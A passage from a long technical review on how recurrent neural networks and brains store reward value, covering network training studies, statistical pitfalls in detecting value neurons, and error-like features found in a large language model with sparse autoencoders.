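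The researchers then ran the trained networks on the task with each network's own choices determining its outcomes. In the mouse-like networks, units that carried the value difference one step before the choice continued to carry it through the rest of the ten-step trial. This persistent code developed even though the training score did not measure the units' activity.

A fitted learning rule only estimates value, but the activity of a network's output unit directly measures the strength of its preference for left. Hattori and Komiyama found that both the optimal and the mouse-like networks also coded this preference persistently. The persistence therefore doesn't depend on the fitted rule or on copying the mice's imperfect strategy.

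The persistent code may result partly from the design of the task. The time between choices varied, and a network's output weights are the same at every step, so the value had to be in a pattern that the output weights could decode whenever a choice came. If the pattern changed at each step, the network would need an extra mechanism to restore a decodable one at an unpredictable moment. The variable pause in the mouse task may favour a persistent code for the same reason.

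The activity of untrained networks was tangled when plotted along the value axis and the main directions of change within a trial. With training, it formed separate loops stacked by value, as in the cylindrical dynamics of the mouse retrosplenial cortex. The loops in mice had roughly the same width at every value, but the width varied in the networks. Hattori and Komiyama suggest that the brain is subject to biological constraints that the training left out. A simpler possibility is that units near their maximum activity respond less to the same input, so the width of a loop depends on the value already stored. Under either explanation, stacking by value seems to be more general than constant loop width.

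### Reading a code under noise

If persistent codes appear so readily, they may be useful to whatever circuit receives them. Hattori and Komiyama tested this with simulated populations of 200 neurons over five time steps. They generated the value difference in four kinds of code:

- In the persistent code, the same 20% of neurons carried value at every step. The strength of their tuning came from neurons recorded in the retrosplenial cortex.
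- In a shuffled code, the researchers reassigned the tuning to random neurons at each step, so a neuron could carry value at several steps.
- A stricter version allowed each neuron to carry value at only one step.
- In the sequence code, neurons were either on or off, and each of ten ranges of value had its own order of activation.

Shuffling leaves the total information about value at each step unchanged. The team trained a separate recurrent network of 40 units to recover the value difference from each code, at several levels of noise. The networks that received the persistent code were the most accurate, especially when the noise was high. They also tolerated damage better when the researchers added noise to their weights or removed connections or units.

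A calculation for a simple linear receiver shows how such an advantage can arise. Suppose each neuron's noise is independent from step to step. With a persistent code, the receiver can use one set of weights and add up five readings. This raises the signal five times but the noise only √5 times, so the result is 2.2 times as clear as a single reading. If value moves to entirely different neurons at every step, a receiver with fixed weights also picks up the noise of the four idle groups, as described earlier. Adding up the five readings then only offsets this extra noise, so the result is no clearer than one reading from the right group.

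A receiver with a clock could change its weights at each step and get the full advantage with a changing code. The benefit of persistence therefore depends on the code, the receiver and the noise. If a neuron's error lasted through all five steps, reading the same neuron again would not reduce it, and a receiver with a clock could do better with the changing code. Neurons often have slow fluctuations of this kind, so the advantage of persistence could be smaller in a brain than in the simulation.

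These networks learned with the correct value as a target, which a brain area seldom receives. Hattori and Komiyama therefore also trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few units and then try to reconstruct it. When the input was retrosplenial activity, value was the dominant signal in the compressed units, even though the training used no value labels. Across the six cortical areas, the autoencoders extracted a stronger value signal from those with more persistent codes. Rearranging the retrosplenial neurons to increase persistence strengthened the extracted signal, and shuffling them weakened it.

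In a final simulation, the researchers passed retrosplenial activity through five layers of randomly connected units, with a 20% chance of a connection between any two units in neighbouring layers. Value could still be read from later layers, but fewer units carried it, the code became less persistent and the stacked loops became tangled. Leakage from retrosplenial cortex could therefore be enough to produce the weak value signals in areas such as the primary visual cortex, but the simulation does not establish that this happens in mice. Leaked signals might still serve some purpose in the areas that receive them.

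### Networks taught when to switch

Kim and colleagues trained 40 networks on a version of the monkey reversal task. Their teacher was neither an animal nor a list of correct choices. Training had four steps:

1. The network plays a block of 24 trials and receives feedback after each choice.
2. A Bayesian model examines all the choices and outcomes in the block and infers when the odds swapped.
3. The target is to choose the initially better option until a few trials after that point, and the other option from then on.
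4. The training algorithm changes the weights to bring the network's choices closer to the target.

The delay in step 3 mimics the monkeys' behavior, since they usually switched a few trials late. The Bayesian model uses data from the whole block, while the network's choice can depend only on the trials so far. Training does not use reward. The outcome only determines which of four feedback patterns the network receives, one for each combination of choice (left or right) and outcome (rewarded or not). Because each pattern already combines choice and outcome, these networks do not need the detectors described above.

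Each unit had a time constant of 20 milliseconds and each trial lasted 500 milliseconds, so the memory had to last 25 times as long as a unit's own activity. This is a harder test than four or five steps, but still far short of the 300 time constants in a six-second pause. To save computer memory, the networks contained only inhibitory units, which a constant input kept active.

The trained networks stayed with one option through occasional failures and then switched abruptly, as the monkeys did. Activity along their reversal-probability axis also rose until the switch and then fell, and a running sum of steps that depended on the outcomes reproduced this pattern. Feedback pushed the activity up this axis while the recurrent connections pushed it down. A failure strengthened both pushes by about the same factor, which increased the difference between them, and a reward weakened both, which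 reduced it. This differs from an integrator that receives positive inputs after one outcome and negative inputs after the other.

### The effect of having to wait

Activity along the reversal-probability axis was steady while the monkeys fixated. When Kim and colleagues trained networks without an equivalent of fixation, activity along this axis kept moving before the choice. They then added a fixation constraint, a term in the training score that required the choice output to stay at zero until it was time to choose. With this constraint, the activity settled and stayed almost still during that period. It moved after the cue in both versions.

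The constraint applied only to the output, yet the memory code stopped changing. A steady code during a wait may reflect the need to withhold a response as well as the need to remember. The two-spout task also requires mice to wait before licking, but this can't fully explain the persistence of their code, because the alternation task required the same restraint and produced a less persistent code.

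Other networks trained on reversal-like tasks have shown activity closer to a line attractor. Kim and colleagues point to the networks of Schaeffer and colleagues (2020), which behaved like a Bayesian observer without being trained to imitate one. Trials in that study lasted only a few time steps, which left little time for activity to change within a trial. In its published evaluation of the paper by Kim and colleagues, eLife rated the evidence as incomplete, citing problems with the networks' training and the analysis of their dynamics.

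### Pushing a trained network

To test whether the reversal-probability axis affects choices, Kim and colleagues pushed the networks' activity while the cue was on, shortly before the choice. They pushed along the axis, against it or in a random direction, either on the trial when the network would have switched or on one of the two trials before.

| Direction of push | Expected meaning | Effect on the switch |
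|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | A reversal is more likely | Earlier, when applied before the usual switch trial |
| Against the axis | A reversal is less likely | Later |
| Random | None | Much weaker |

Stronger pushes had larger effects. Pushing against the axis also raised activity along the choice axis, which represents the preference for the old option. Pushing the other way did not clearly lower that activity, so the effects were not symmetric.

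These results show that the axis influences choices in the networks. The monkey recordings could not show this for the monkeys because they provided only correlations. The results are less direct evidence about memory, since a push along the axis can make the network switch on the same trial, which requires no storage. The shift in activity was largest when the push ended and then faded gradually.

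Pushes against the axis are more informative, particularly those on the trials before the switch. The network would normally have stayed with the old option on those trials, and the push only reinforces that choice, so its choice and feedback should usually be the same as without the push. Yet the later switch was delayed, though by less than when the push came on the switch trial itself. Most likely, part of the push persisted in the network's activity into the next trial, since the weights were frozen and could not have stored it. The equivalent experiment in a monkey would be harder to interpret, because synapses could also have changed.

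### Reward or correct answers on the same task

In the preprint *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained one group of networks with reward and another with the correct answers. Both groups used the same network design and learned the same perceptual decision tasks, a comparison that none of the studies described so far made. In one task, a network of 250 units received two noisy streams of evidence and a cue indicating which one to use. After a delay, it had to report whether the evidence in that stream was positive or negative. A simpler task had no such cue.

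The researchers then held the stimulus on for longer than usual. The activity settled either at a fixed point or into a quasi-periodic attractor, a lasting oscillation that never repeats exactly. They told the two apart by the largest eigenvalue of the connections among the active units. At a stable fixed point, its magnitude is below 1. If a pair of eigenvalues that produces rotation has a magnitude above 1, the activity spirals outwards until some units switch on or off, which limits its growth.

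Oscillations were much more common in the reward-trained networks, mainly when the evidence was weak. Networks trained by supervision on correct answers nearly always had fixed points. The groups of units that responded to positive and to negative evidence were similar in size in the reward-trained networks but uneven in the supervised ones. Both types of network held the final decision at stable fixed points.

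Kononov and colleagues gave all the networks the same architecture and stopped training once a network reached 95% accuracy, so differences in final performance cannot explain the result. They also varied the range of the random starting weights. Reward-trained networks had more oscillations than supervised networks at every range. Widening the range greatly increased the number of oscillations in reward-trained networks but had almost no effect on supervised ones. Two laboratories that both train by reward could therefore find different dynamics if they use different ranges of starting weights.

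Stopping at the same accuracy does not equalise the amount of training, and the groups also had to produce different outputs. The supervised networks had a target at every time step, and had to keep fixating until the last step. Kim and colleagues found that this kind of requirement made activity settle. The fixed points may therefore come partly from the step-by-step targets rather than from the absence of reward itself.

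The researchers argue that the oscillations help networks combine ambiguous evidence, because the oscillations became more common as performance improved. They did not disrupt the oscillations to see whether performance fell, and left that to future work. The result is also only indirect evidence about value storage. A stored value has to persist through a pause without input, but the stimulus stayed on throughout the test, and the networks did not have to carry evidence over to the next trial.

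### Activity outside the main axes

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) used reward to train networks to find a reward zone on a virtual track. Each network received its speed as input and chose at every step whether to go or stop. On half of the trials, no cue marked the zone, so the network had to add up its speed to track its location. The running total represented location rather than value, but the problem of adding up inputs is the same.

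The network represented location along a loop in the two main dimensions of its activity. During stops that earned no reward, it held its location on a line attractor, so reward training can produce a line attractor. When the researchers clamped activity in these two dimensions at the values for a place far from the reward zone, the network did not stop anywhere on the track. When they clamped it at the values for a place at or just before the zone, the network stopped everywhere. As when Kim and colleagues pushed activity, a few dimensions determined behaviour.

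In the network that Hawes and Nolan analysed in most detail, four dimensions were enough to track location, but the network needed 15 to earn nearly all the rewards and more than 35 when its speed differed from training. The sixth dimension accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity, but holding it constant reduced performance without the cue by 93%. A change in speed briefly disturbed the stored location, and activity from many weak connection patterns corrected the error one step later. When the researchers removed those patterns, the error remained.

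A value axis may hold most of the decodable value while activity outside it keeps the value accurate, and an analysis that discards the other dimensions would miss that contribution. Hawes and Nolan could shift the network's stopping place by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units when they selected units by their effect on behaviour, but they needed more when they selected units by their contribution to the main dimensions. An experiment that stimulates cortical neurons chosen only for their value coding could therefore miss the ones that matter most for the choice.

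### What survives a change of training method

| Finding | Trained by reward | Taught correct, copied or Bayesian choices |
|---|---|---|
| The network adjusts to outcomes with frozen weights | Yes | Yes |
| Value, or evidence of a reversal, can be read before the choice | Yes | Yes |
| The same units carry value throughout a trial | Not established | Yes, in the two-spout task |
| The stored quantity stays still during a wait | Yes, for location during stops | In the reversal task, only with a fixation constraint |
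| Changing activity along the main axes changes behaviour | Yes, for location | Yes, for reversal probability |
| Activity oscillates under a constant stimulus | Often | Rarely |

The best-supported finding is that a recurrent network can learn from outcomes through its activity alone. This holds for networks trained using reward, ideal choices, mouse choices or a Bayesian observer, and across different unit types and trial lengths. However, all of these networks had frozen weights during the task, so they could learn only through activity. Their agreement therefore cannot show that this works better than changing weights, or that brains learn this way.

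The evidence that these networks develop a persistent value code like the one in the retrosplenial cortex is limited to supervised training. Hattori and Komiyama found such a code in networks trained to reproduce either ideal choices or mouse choices. In networks trained with reward on the same task, Hattori and colleagues measured how accurately value could be decoded and how similar the coding axes were from one session to the next, but a dynamic code could score well on both measures. Researchers could test whether reward training also produces a persistent code by training one architecture on the two-spout task with reward, with ideal choices and with mouse choices, and then computing the persistency index for each.

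The strategy a network learns depends strongly on its training. Networks rewarded for obtaining water learned to exploit baiting, while those trained on mouse choices reproduced the mice's failure to do so. How activity moves within a trial depends at least as much on the trial's length and on whether the network has to withhold a response as on its training. When a network and a brain area show similar dynamics, it makes sense to vary those two features before attributing the similarity to learning from reward.

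## False findings and missed codes

Most of the evidence for persistent value codes comes from regression and decoding. Both methods can falsely identify neurons as encoding value, and both can miss value that a circuit is storing. False findings are a particular risk because a stored value changes slowly, and two unrelated slow signals are often correlated by chance.

### Slow signals that match by chance

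Suppose a neuron's firing rate drifts during a session, perhaps because the mouse is getting less thirsty. The value difference also changes slowly, since the better side switches only every 60 to 80 trials. If both happen to rise for the first hundred trials and then fall, they will correlate, even though neither affects the other.

An ordinary significance test treats each trial as a fresh piece of evidence. How wrong this is depends on autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal on one trial and the same signal on the next. Let *a* be the autocorrelation of the value and *b* that of the neuron, and suppose that both correlations fade by a constant proportion with each further trial. Then *n* trials are worth only about

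n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With 500 trials and an autocorrelation of 0.95 in each signal, that is about 26. The ordinary test still assumes 500, so its standard error is too small by a factor of 4.4. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about two times in three.

| Autocorrelation of the neuron (value fixed at 0.95) | Effective number of trials | False positives in a 5% test |
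|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 178 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 68 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 26 | 66% |

The problem arises only when both signals are slow and slow activity remains after the regression has accounted for value. As a reviewer of *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* pointed out, slow activity that value itself causes is harmless.

The correlation between spike counts on neighbouring trials is a poor guide to the risk of false positives, because random spiking obscures slow changes in the underlying rate. The rat neurons in that paper had an average autocorrelation of only 0.19 before the choice. A rate that keeps 80% of its deviation from one trial to the next could produce this figure, and so could a rate that keeps 98%, if spiking noise hides more of it. Extending the calculation to all later trials gives a false-positive rate of about 22% in the first case and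 43% in the second.

Drift can also look like persistence. It affects the whole trial in the same way, so a neuron whose activity correlates with value by chance will show that correlation in every time bin and appear to keep its tuning. The formula given earlier for a large population yields persistency indices of about 0.37 and 0.60 for the two kinds of drifting neuron just described, although neither carries any value information.

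Hattori and Komiyama compared their count of value neurons with a control in which they shuffled the value difference across trials. Shuffling makes value change quickly, so this control does not test whether slow drift in activity correlates by chance with slow changes in value. They also found that population activity moved in opposite directions after value rose and after it fell. This is better evidence, because drift should not depend on outcomes.

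Decoders have the same weakness. If hundreds of neurons drift at different speeds, their combined activity indicates how much of the session has passed, and value also varies with elapsed time. Testing on new trials does not expose the error if those trials are interspersed among the training trials, because the decoder can identify the part of the session and output the value that was typical of it.

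### Neurons that pass without coding value

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this problem undermined the evidence for action values in the striatum. Researchers had usually regressed a neuron's spike count on the two action values and called it an action-value neuron if exactly one of them had a significant weight, a criterion that 9.5% of neurons would meet by chance.

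They first applied the test to simulated neurons whose firing depended on one action value, then to simulated neurons whose firing rates took a small random step on every trial and to real neurons from unrelated experiments. For every group that did not code value, they took the values from simulated sessions unrelated to the neurons.

| Neurons tested | Did they code these values? | Classed as action-value neurons |
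|---|---|---|
| Simulated action-value neurons | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated drifting neurons | No | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex (89 neurons) | No | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | No | 23% |
| Rat nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum | No | 43% |

The test detected value equally often in neurons that coded it and neurons whose firing drifted at random. Published studies of the striatum had reported action-value coding in 10% to 40% of neurons, so their counts could not show that action-value neurons existed. Lengthening the experiment by doubling the number of blocks did not lower the error rate, and if a neuron's firing rate wanders without limit, more trials make false positives more common.

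Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A drifting neuron should match both about equally well, while a real action-value neuron should match its own session better. This test reduced the share of simulated drifting neurons wrongly classified as action-value neurons from 42% to about 10%, the level expected by chance. It also detected fewer of the real action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%.

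They then reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, this time using the rats' own action values. At a stricter threshold of 1%, the ordinary test classed 32% as action-value neurons and the new test 3.6%. Chance would give about 2%. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the striatum encodes action values, but did not claim that it doesn't.

### The reply from eight brain areas

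Shin and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reanalysis of their own recordings from 27 rats. They examined neural activity in the last two seconds of a delay before the rats ran to choose a maze arm. They used four controls to compare the real match between activity and value with matches that could only be accidental.

| Control | What it substitutes | Areas with more action-value neurons than chance |
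|---|---|---|
| Session permutation | Values from other sessions | Several, including striatum, orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus |
| Pseudosession | Values from simulated sessions, using the same rat's fitted learning model | Seven of eight |
| Fourier phase randomisation | Activity with the same slow and fast fluctuations at different times | Seven of eight |
| Amplitude-adjusted version | The same, but keeping the original set of spike counts | Seven of eight |

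The last two controls split a neuron's activity into a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. They keep the size of each wave, which preserves the neuron's autocorrelation, and shift each wave by a random amount, which destroys any real alignment with value. On simulated neurons, all four controls gave false-positive rates close to the expected 5%. Only the dorsolateral striatum failed the last three controls.

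Session permutation may be too strict for this task. The better arm changed at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials in every session, so values in different sessions tended to move together or in opposite directions. The activity of a neuron that coded value in its own session would therefore also correlate with values from many other sessions, and the neuron could fail the test.

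However, an area can pass the test with few action-value neurons. With a chance level of 5%, about 50 of the 782 neurons in the orbitofrontal sample, or 6.4%, would be enough for a significant result. The reply shows that drift cannot explain all the action-value signals in these areas, but an above-chance result alone does not show that the signals are common.

The published reviews show why the paper relies on these controls instead of a correction for autocorrelation. In an earlier draft, the researchers fitted statistical models of the leftover autocorrelation, but these still gave too many false positives. They also tried and failed to simulate neurons with the full pattern of autocorrelation in their data. They suspected that real activity fluctuates on many time scales at once. This may also explain why researchers disagree about a simpler remedy, adding the neuron's last few spike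 counts to the regression. It worked on the simulated neurons of Shin and colleagues, which drifted fairly quickly, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it failed on random-walk neurons and unrelated recordings.

Another approach is to analyse changes from one trial to the next. If a signal has an autocorrelation of 0.95, its trial-to-trial changes are almost independent, so an ordinary test becomes nearly valid again. But those changes are small, and subtracting two spike counts increases the noise. The value signal becomes about 4.5 times weaker relative to the noise, so this test will miss many real value neurons.

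### A preference without action values

Even a real relationship with value can be misread. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number, *W*, and never estimates how much reward either action brings. *W* sets the policy, which is the probability of choosing each action:

P_left = 1 / (1 + exp(−W))

change in W = α · (2R − 1) · (a − P_left)

*R* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and *a* is 1 for a left choice and 0 for a right one. Suppose the learner has a 0.62 probability of choosing left, and it does so. *W* then rises by α × 0.38 if the learner gets a reward and falls by the same amount if it doesn't. The learner comes to prefer the better side, and researchers can fit action values to its choices as they would for a mouse.

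When the simulated neurons coded only this policy, the standard test classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. Policy depends on the balance between the two options, so it correlates positively with one fitted value and negatively with the other. With noisy spiking, often only one of these correlations reaches significance. If each independently reached significance 40% of the time, exactly one would do so 48% of the time. With the animal's choice added to the regression, the test still misclassified 36% of the policy neurons.

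The sum of the action values can distinguish policy neurons from action-value neurons. If both values vary equally, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference, so a policy neuron should follow only the difference, while an action-value neuron should follow both the sum and the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested this in a simulated task that randomly mixed four cues, each with its own pair of reward probabilities. They regressed late activity on the true probabilities, which do not drift. Of the action-value neurons, 32% passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

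This design would be less useful for studying persistence, because an animal that gets a cue on every trial doesn't need to keep a running value active. The two-spout task requires that memory, but its slowly changing values also create the statistical problem.

Shin and colleagues found that, depending on the brain area, 26% to 63% of rats' action-value neurons also followed the sum of the action values, and 13% to 43% followed the difference between them. At most 23% responded only to an action value. Every rat brain area tested represented the sum more strongly than the difference, which policy coding alone would not produce.

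Some of the paper's reviewers doubted that such counts could settle the question. The difference between two values is not a policy, because the probability of a choice is an S-shaped function of that difference. The sum and difference are also combinations of the two action values, so a regression cannot establish whether the brain uses that pair or the action values themselves.

For the two-spout task, a persistent signal for the value difference may therefore be a stored preference. The mouse would still have to update and hold that preference as a graded memory, so the question of how activity persists remains the same. But the signal would not show that the brain stores two action values and subtracts them. Bari and colleagues found that prefrontal signals for the difference lasted while those for the total decayed, which would fit either account.

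### Values from the wrong learning rule

The fitted values also depend on the learning rate, and a poor choice may be hard to notice. Suppose a neuron tracks a value with a learning rate of 0.1, but the researcher fits a rate of 0.3. If outcomes are independent from trial to trial, the two values still correlate at 0.84, so a regression would probably identify a value neuron without revealing that the learning rate was wrong. Agreement between neural activity and fitted values is therefore weak evidence for the exact rule used to compute those values.

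Simpler quantities, such as the number of rewards in the last five trials, can also match a fitted value. A fair comparison would include them and test which quantity best predicts activity on new blocks of trials. In artificial networks, researchers can use the output unit's preference instead of a fitted rule, as Hattori and Komiyama did.

### Value that leaks between areas

A brain area can carry a real signal that plays no part in what the area does. Suppose value accounts for 2% of all the variation in one population's activity, and each neuron in the next area sums the activity of many of those neurons with random weights. Value then accounts for about 2% of the variation in a typical receiving neuron's input. With 500 independent trials and no further noise, an ordinary test would find value in more than half of the receiving neurons, even though no learning had directed the signal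 there.

In the leakage simulation described earlier, Hattori and Komiyama found that the share of units carrying value fell faster from layer to layer when connections were sparser. Activity from the posterior parietal and posterior premotor cortex spread in much the same way.

The persistence of the input also affected how many downstream units carried value, even though the researchers kept the total amount of value information in the input constant. A code that favours reliable storage may therefore also appear in areas that do not use it.

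A decoder cannot show how much leakage contributes in the brain. Silencing an area is more informative. In the mouse experiment described earlier, silencing the posterior parietal cortex did not reduce the animals' use of past rewards, even though value could be decoded from that area.

### An axis that correlates but does not compute

The axis that regression finds for a variable may differ from the one the network uses. Kim and colleagues used regression to find the axis for reversal probability in their networks, and a reviewer raised this objection. The reviewer argued that they should derive the axis from the network's update rule, by calculating how its next state depends on its current state and inputs. Kim and colleagues accepted that their method might not isolate the right activity, and left other methods to future work.

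The push experiment described earlier partly answers the objection, because pushes along the axis affected the networks' choices much more than random pushes did. But an imprecise axis could also pass this test. If the fitted axis were 60 degrees away from the one that matters, a push along it would still have half the effect of a push along the correct axis. In a network of 200 units, a push in a random direction would typically have only 7% of that effect. A push along the fitted axis would therefore have about seven times the effect of a random push, even though most of it would be in directions that don't matter.

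In an artificial network, researchers could calculate which small push to the activity changes the next choice most and measure its angle to the regression axis. They could then remove the part of the regression axis that points in this direction and push the activity along the rest. If the choice did not change, the rest of the axis would correlate with value but have no direct effect on the next choice.

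Another reviewer noted that the analyses aligned trials to the switch in behaviour instead of the true reversal of the odds. Monkeys usually switch after several failures, so anything that rises after failures will seem to build up before a switch and fall after it. The researchers replied that earlier work had linked neural activity to the behavioural switch, and that they were mainly showing that activity on successive trials stayed separate. Aligning the trials to the true reversal would show how much of the rise and fall comes from selecting trials by what the monkey did.

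The same reviewer objected to estimating stability from the position along one axis alone. Activity elsewhere in the population can push the state along that axis or pull it back, so the axis may look stable or unstable because of dimensions the analysis discarded. The reviewer suggested first analysing the dynamics of the whole population, then projecting the result onto the axis.

### When the axis or the baseline moves

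The most familiar way to miss a value code is to test one fixed decoder on a code that changes. If the value axis turns by 60 degrees between the pause and the cue, a decoder fitted during the pause responds half as strongly to value at the cue. If the axis turns by 90 degrees, the decoder doesn't respond to value at all, as in the earlier example where value moved from one neuron to another.

A decoder can also fail when the axis stays the same but the whole population's activity shifts along it. Suppose the true value differences on two trials are 0.10 and 0.29, and a cue adds 0.50 to both readings, so the decoder gives 0.60 and 0.79. These errors are large, but the decoder still puts the trials in the right order and preserves the 0.19 difference between them.

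In the monkey recordings of Kim and colleagues, population activity also shifted after the cue while successive trials kept their order. A researcher who measures only the size of the decoder's errors could wrongly conclude that the memory had vanished. The decoder's readings would still correlate with the true values, which would show that the memory remained.

### Value stored in silent synapses

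Decoders of neural activity miss a value that is stored in the connections while the neurons are quiet. In the synaptic circuit of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, neurons are active during the pause only because they receive a constant background input. Without that input, their resting activity would be zero at every connection strength. If the input returned, activity would settle at the levels in the earlier example, such as 0.71 after a reward and 0.38 after no reward.

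A recording from the silent pause would suggest that the circuit had lost the value, but the value would return at the next cue. An experimenter could detect the memory before that cue by delivering the same brief input on every trial and decoding the value from the response. If synapses hold the value, the response should be larger when the value is high. In an ideal linear integrator, the input would add the same amount of activity at every value.

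If the response to the input does not change, value might still be stored in synapses that the input did not reach. The input might also disturb the memory, so the experimenter should check that it does not change the next choice.

### Curved codes

A linear probe detects activity that rises or falls steadily with value. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when the two sides are equally good and 10 times a second when either side is better by 0.5. If the left side is better as often as the right, linear regression gives this neuron a weight of zero. The neuron indicates how close the choice is, but not which side is better. Enel and colleagues found units in monkeys that linear regression missed for a similar reason.

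A whole network can also store information in a way that no linear probe finds. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to memorise a sequence of symbols and then repeat it. The networks were built from gated recurrent units, which have gates that control how much of its previous activity each unit keeps. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, encoded a symbol's position in the scale of the activity that stored the symbol, rather than in its direction. The researchers compare this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

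A network could similarly store the digits 3 and 7 along one direction as the number 3.7. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover both digits exactly, but a linear probe for the second digit would do badly because the first digit has ten times as much effect on the stored number. If the digits are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the stored number and the second digit is only 0.10.

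Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 units learned to keep each position in its own linear subspace, where a linear probe can read it, although their solutions were also compatible with the onion mechanism. A linear probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence that information is absent when the network is small. The actor that Hattori and colleagues trained on the two-spout task had only 50 recurrent units, but it had no gates and learned a different task, so it may not have used the onion mechanism.

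Curved codes also complicate interventions. Csordás and colleagues point out that most causal tests move activity along a straight direction. In the decimal example, adding 0.5 to 3.7 gives 4.2, which changes the first digit from 3 to 4 and the second from 7 to 2. An experimenter who wanted to change only the second digit would be confused to see both change.

The learning rule can produce such a code. Suppose the value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the same action brings a reward, then nothing, then another reward. The value goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. No other sequence of three outcomes ends at 0.625, so a precise nonlinear decoder could recover all three outcomes from it. But over a long run of independent outcomes, the correlation between the value and the outcome three trials back is only 0.22. In principle, a circuit that stores only a summary can therefore retain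 more about single outcomes than a linear probe detects.

### Weak and opposite signals

Researchers often simplify a recording by keeping only the few directions with the most variation. This can remove the value signal before they look for it, because most of the variation may lie outside the value axes, as it did in the recordings of Hattori and Komiyama.

A population can carry a clear value signal even when value accounts for little of the variation in each neuron. Suppose value accounts for 1% of the variation in each of 600 neurons, and the rest is independent across neurons. Each neuron's correlation with value is only 0.10, but a suitable weighted sum of all 600 has a correlation of 0.93. A principal component analysis could rank the direction defined by these weights below several larger signals related to movement or time. Keeping only the first few components would then discard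 a value code that another area could read well. In a real population, shared fluctuations would lower the 0.93 correlation if they lay partly along the value axis.

Averaging across neurons is another way to lose a signal. If 300 neurons fire one more spike a second for every 0.1 rise in the value difference, and another 300 fire one fewer, the average firing rate stays the same whatever the difference is. Subtracting the second group's total from the first's recovers the signal. Hattori and Komiyama found neurons with opposite responses in the cortex and note that methods that average the responses of many neurons could miss them. Such methods include functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and electrodes on the scalp or the surface of the brain.

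Significance tests also miss neurons that do encode value because spiking is noisy, as the simulated action-value neurons showed. Testing the whole population at once would usually be more sensitive than testing each neuron separately and counting those that pass.

### Value in language models

Most large language models are transformers, which do not need to carry a running value through a pause. A mechanism called attention lets them draw on all the earlier text as they process each word or part of a word. If that text lists past choices and rewards, the model can recalculate the values before every choice. Finding value in its activity at that moment is therefore much weaker evidence of storage than it would be in a recurrent network, which receives each outcome only once.

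In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for value signals in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model. It was trained to predict the next token, but it could still learn from rewards described in a prompt. In one task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It often found the best sequence of choices, while the smaller 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance.

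The researchers compared the model's activity with the temporal difference error. This extends the reward prediction error to tasks with several steps by also counting the value of the next situation:

error = reward + γ · (best value available next) − (value of the chosen action)

Here γ sets the weight given to future reward. A learning model that used this error predicted Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

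The model represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. This correlation is hard to interpret on its own because the researchers picked the best match from many features in 80 layers.

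Changing the feature gave stronger evidence. When the researchers set it to zero before each choice, the model earned less and its choices fitted the learning rule less well. Removing the most weakly correlated feature in the same layer did not worsen this fit. That control is not very demanding, because the weakly correlated feature may rarely be active, in which case removing it would change little. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else in the task, such as the last reward.

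In a second task, the model read the moves of simulated agents that were learning to cross a grid, and predicted their next moves. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt included the true rewards instead of random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as copying patterns of movement. Removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal difference error made its predictions much worse. Removing the least correlated features from the same layers had little effect.

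A third task contained no rewards. The model predicted the next item in a random walk around a network of linked names, and one feature tracked an error in predicting which names would come up later. Removing that feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, but signals for the error soon recovered in later layers. Evidently, other parts of the model could supply much of the same information, so the model may still use a signal even if removing a feature that carries it changes nothing.

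These results support a causal role for error-like features in a model that nobody had trained to compute them. They do not show whether the model carries a running value from trial to trial or recalculates it from all past rewards each time. Demircan and colleagues do not establish which circuits compute the errors and update the values. They also note that their autoencoders were task-specific and that other models need testing.

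Within a given text, a transformer with 80 layers can update a value at most about 80 times in sequence, because information from one token can reach a later token only in a higher layer, whereas a recurrent network can repeat its update for as long as it runs. A transformer can avoid this limit by combining many rewards in parallel, which attention is well suited to do.

One way to test whether a model stores a running value or recombines the original outcomes each time would be to stop later tokens from attending to the early outcomes while leaving the latest trials visible. The older rewards should still influence the model if the latest trials already contain a running value, but not if the model recombines the original outcomes each time.

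### A check for each error

| Error | Check | Result that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift matches value by chance | Compare activity with values from other sessions, and phase-randomised activity with the real values | The real pairing is no better than the substitutes |
| A decoder identifies the time in the session | Leave out whole blocks when training it | It fails on the missing blocks |
| Policy passes for action value | Test the sum and difference of the values in a task that mixes reward probabilities at random | Activity follows only the difference |
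| The fitted learning rule is wrong | Compare rival rules and simple reward counts on new blocks | Another quantity predicts activity better |
| Value has leaked in from elsewhere | Silence the area briefly on random trials | Past rewards influence choices as much as before |
| The regression axis is not the one in use | In a network, push along the part of the axis that should not affect the choice | The choice stays the same |
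| Lining up trials by behaviour creates a pattern | Line them up by the true reversal | The rise and fall shrinks or disappears |
| The code changes over time | Train a new decoder at the time of testing | The new decoder succeeds where the old one failed |
| The whole population has shifted | Check the correlation as well as the size of the errors | The readings are wrong but in the right order |
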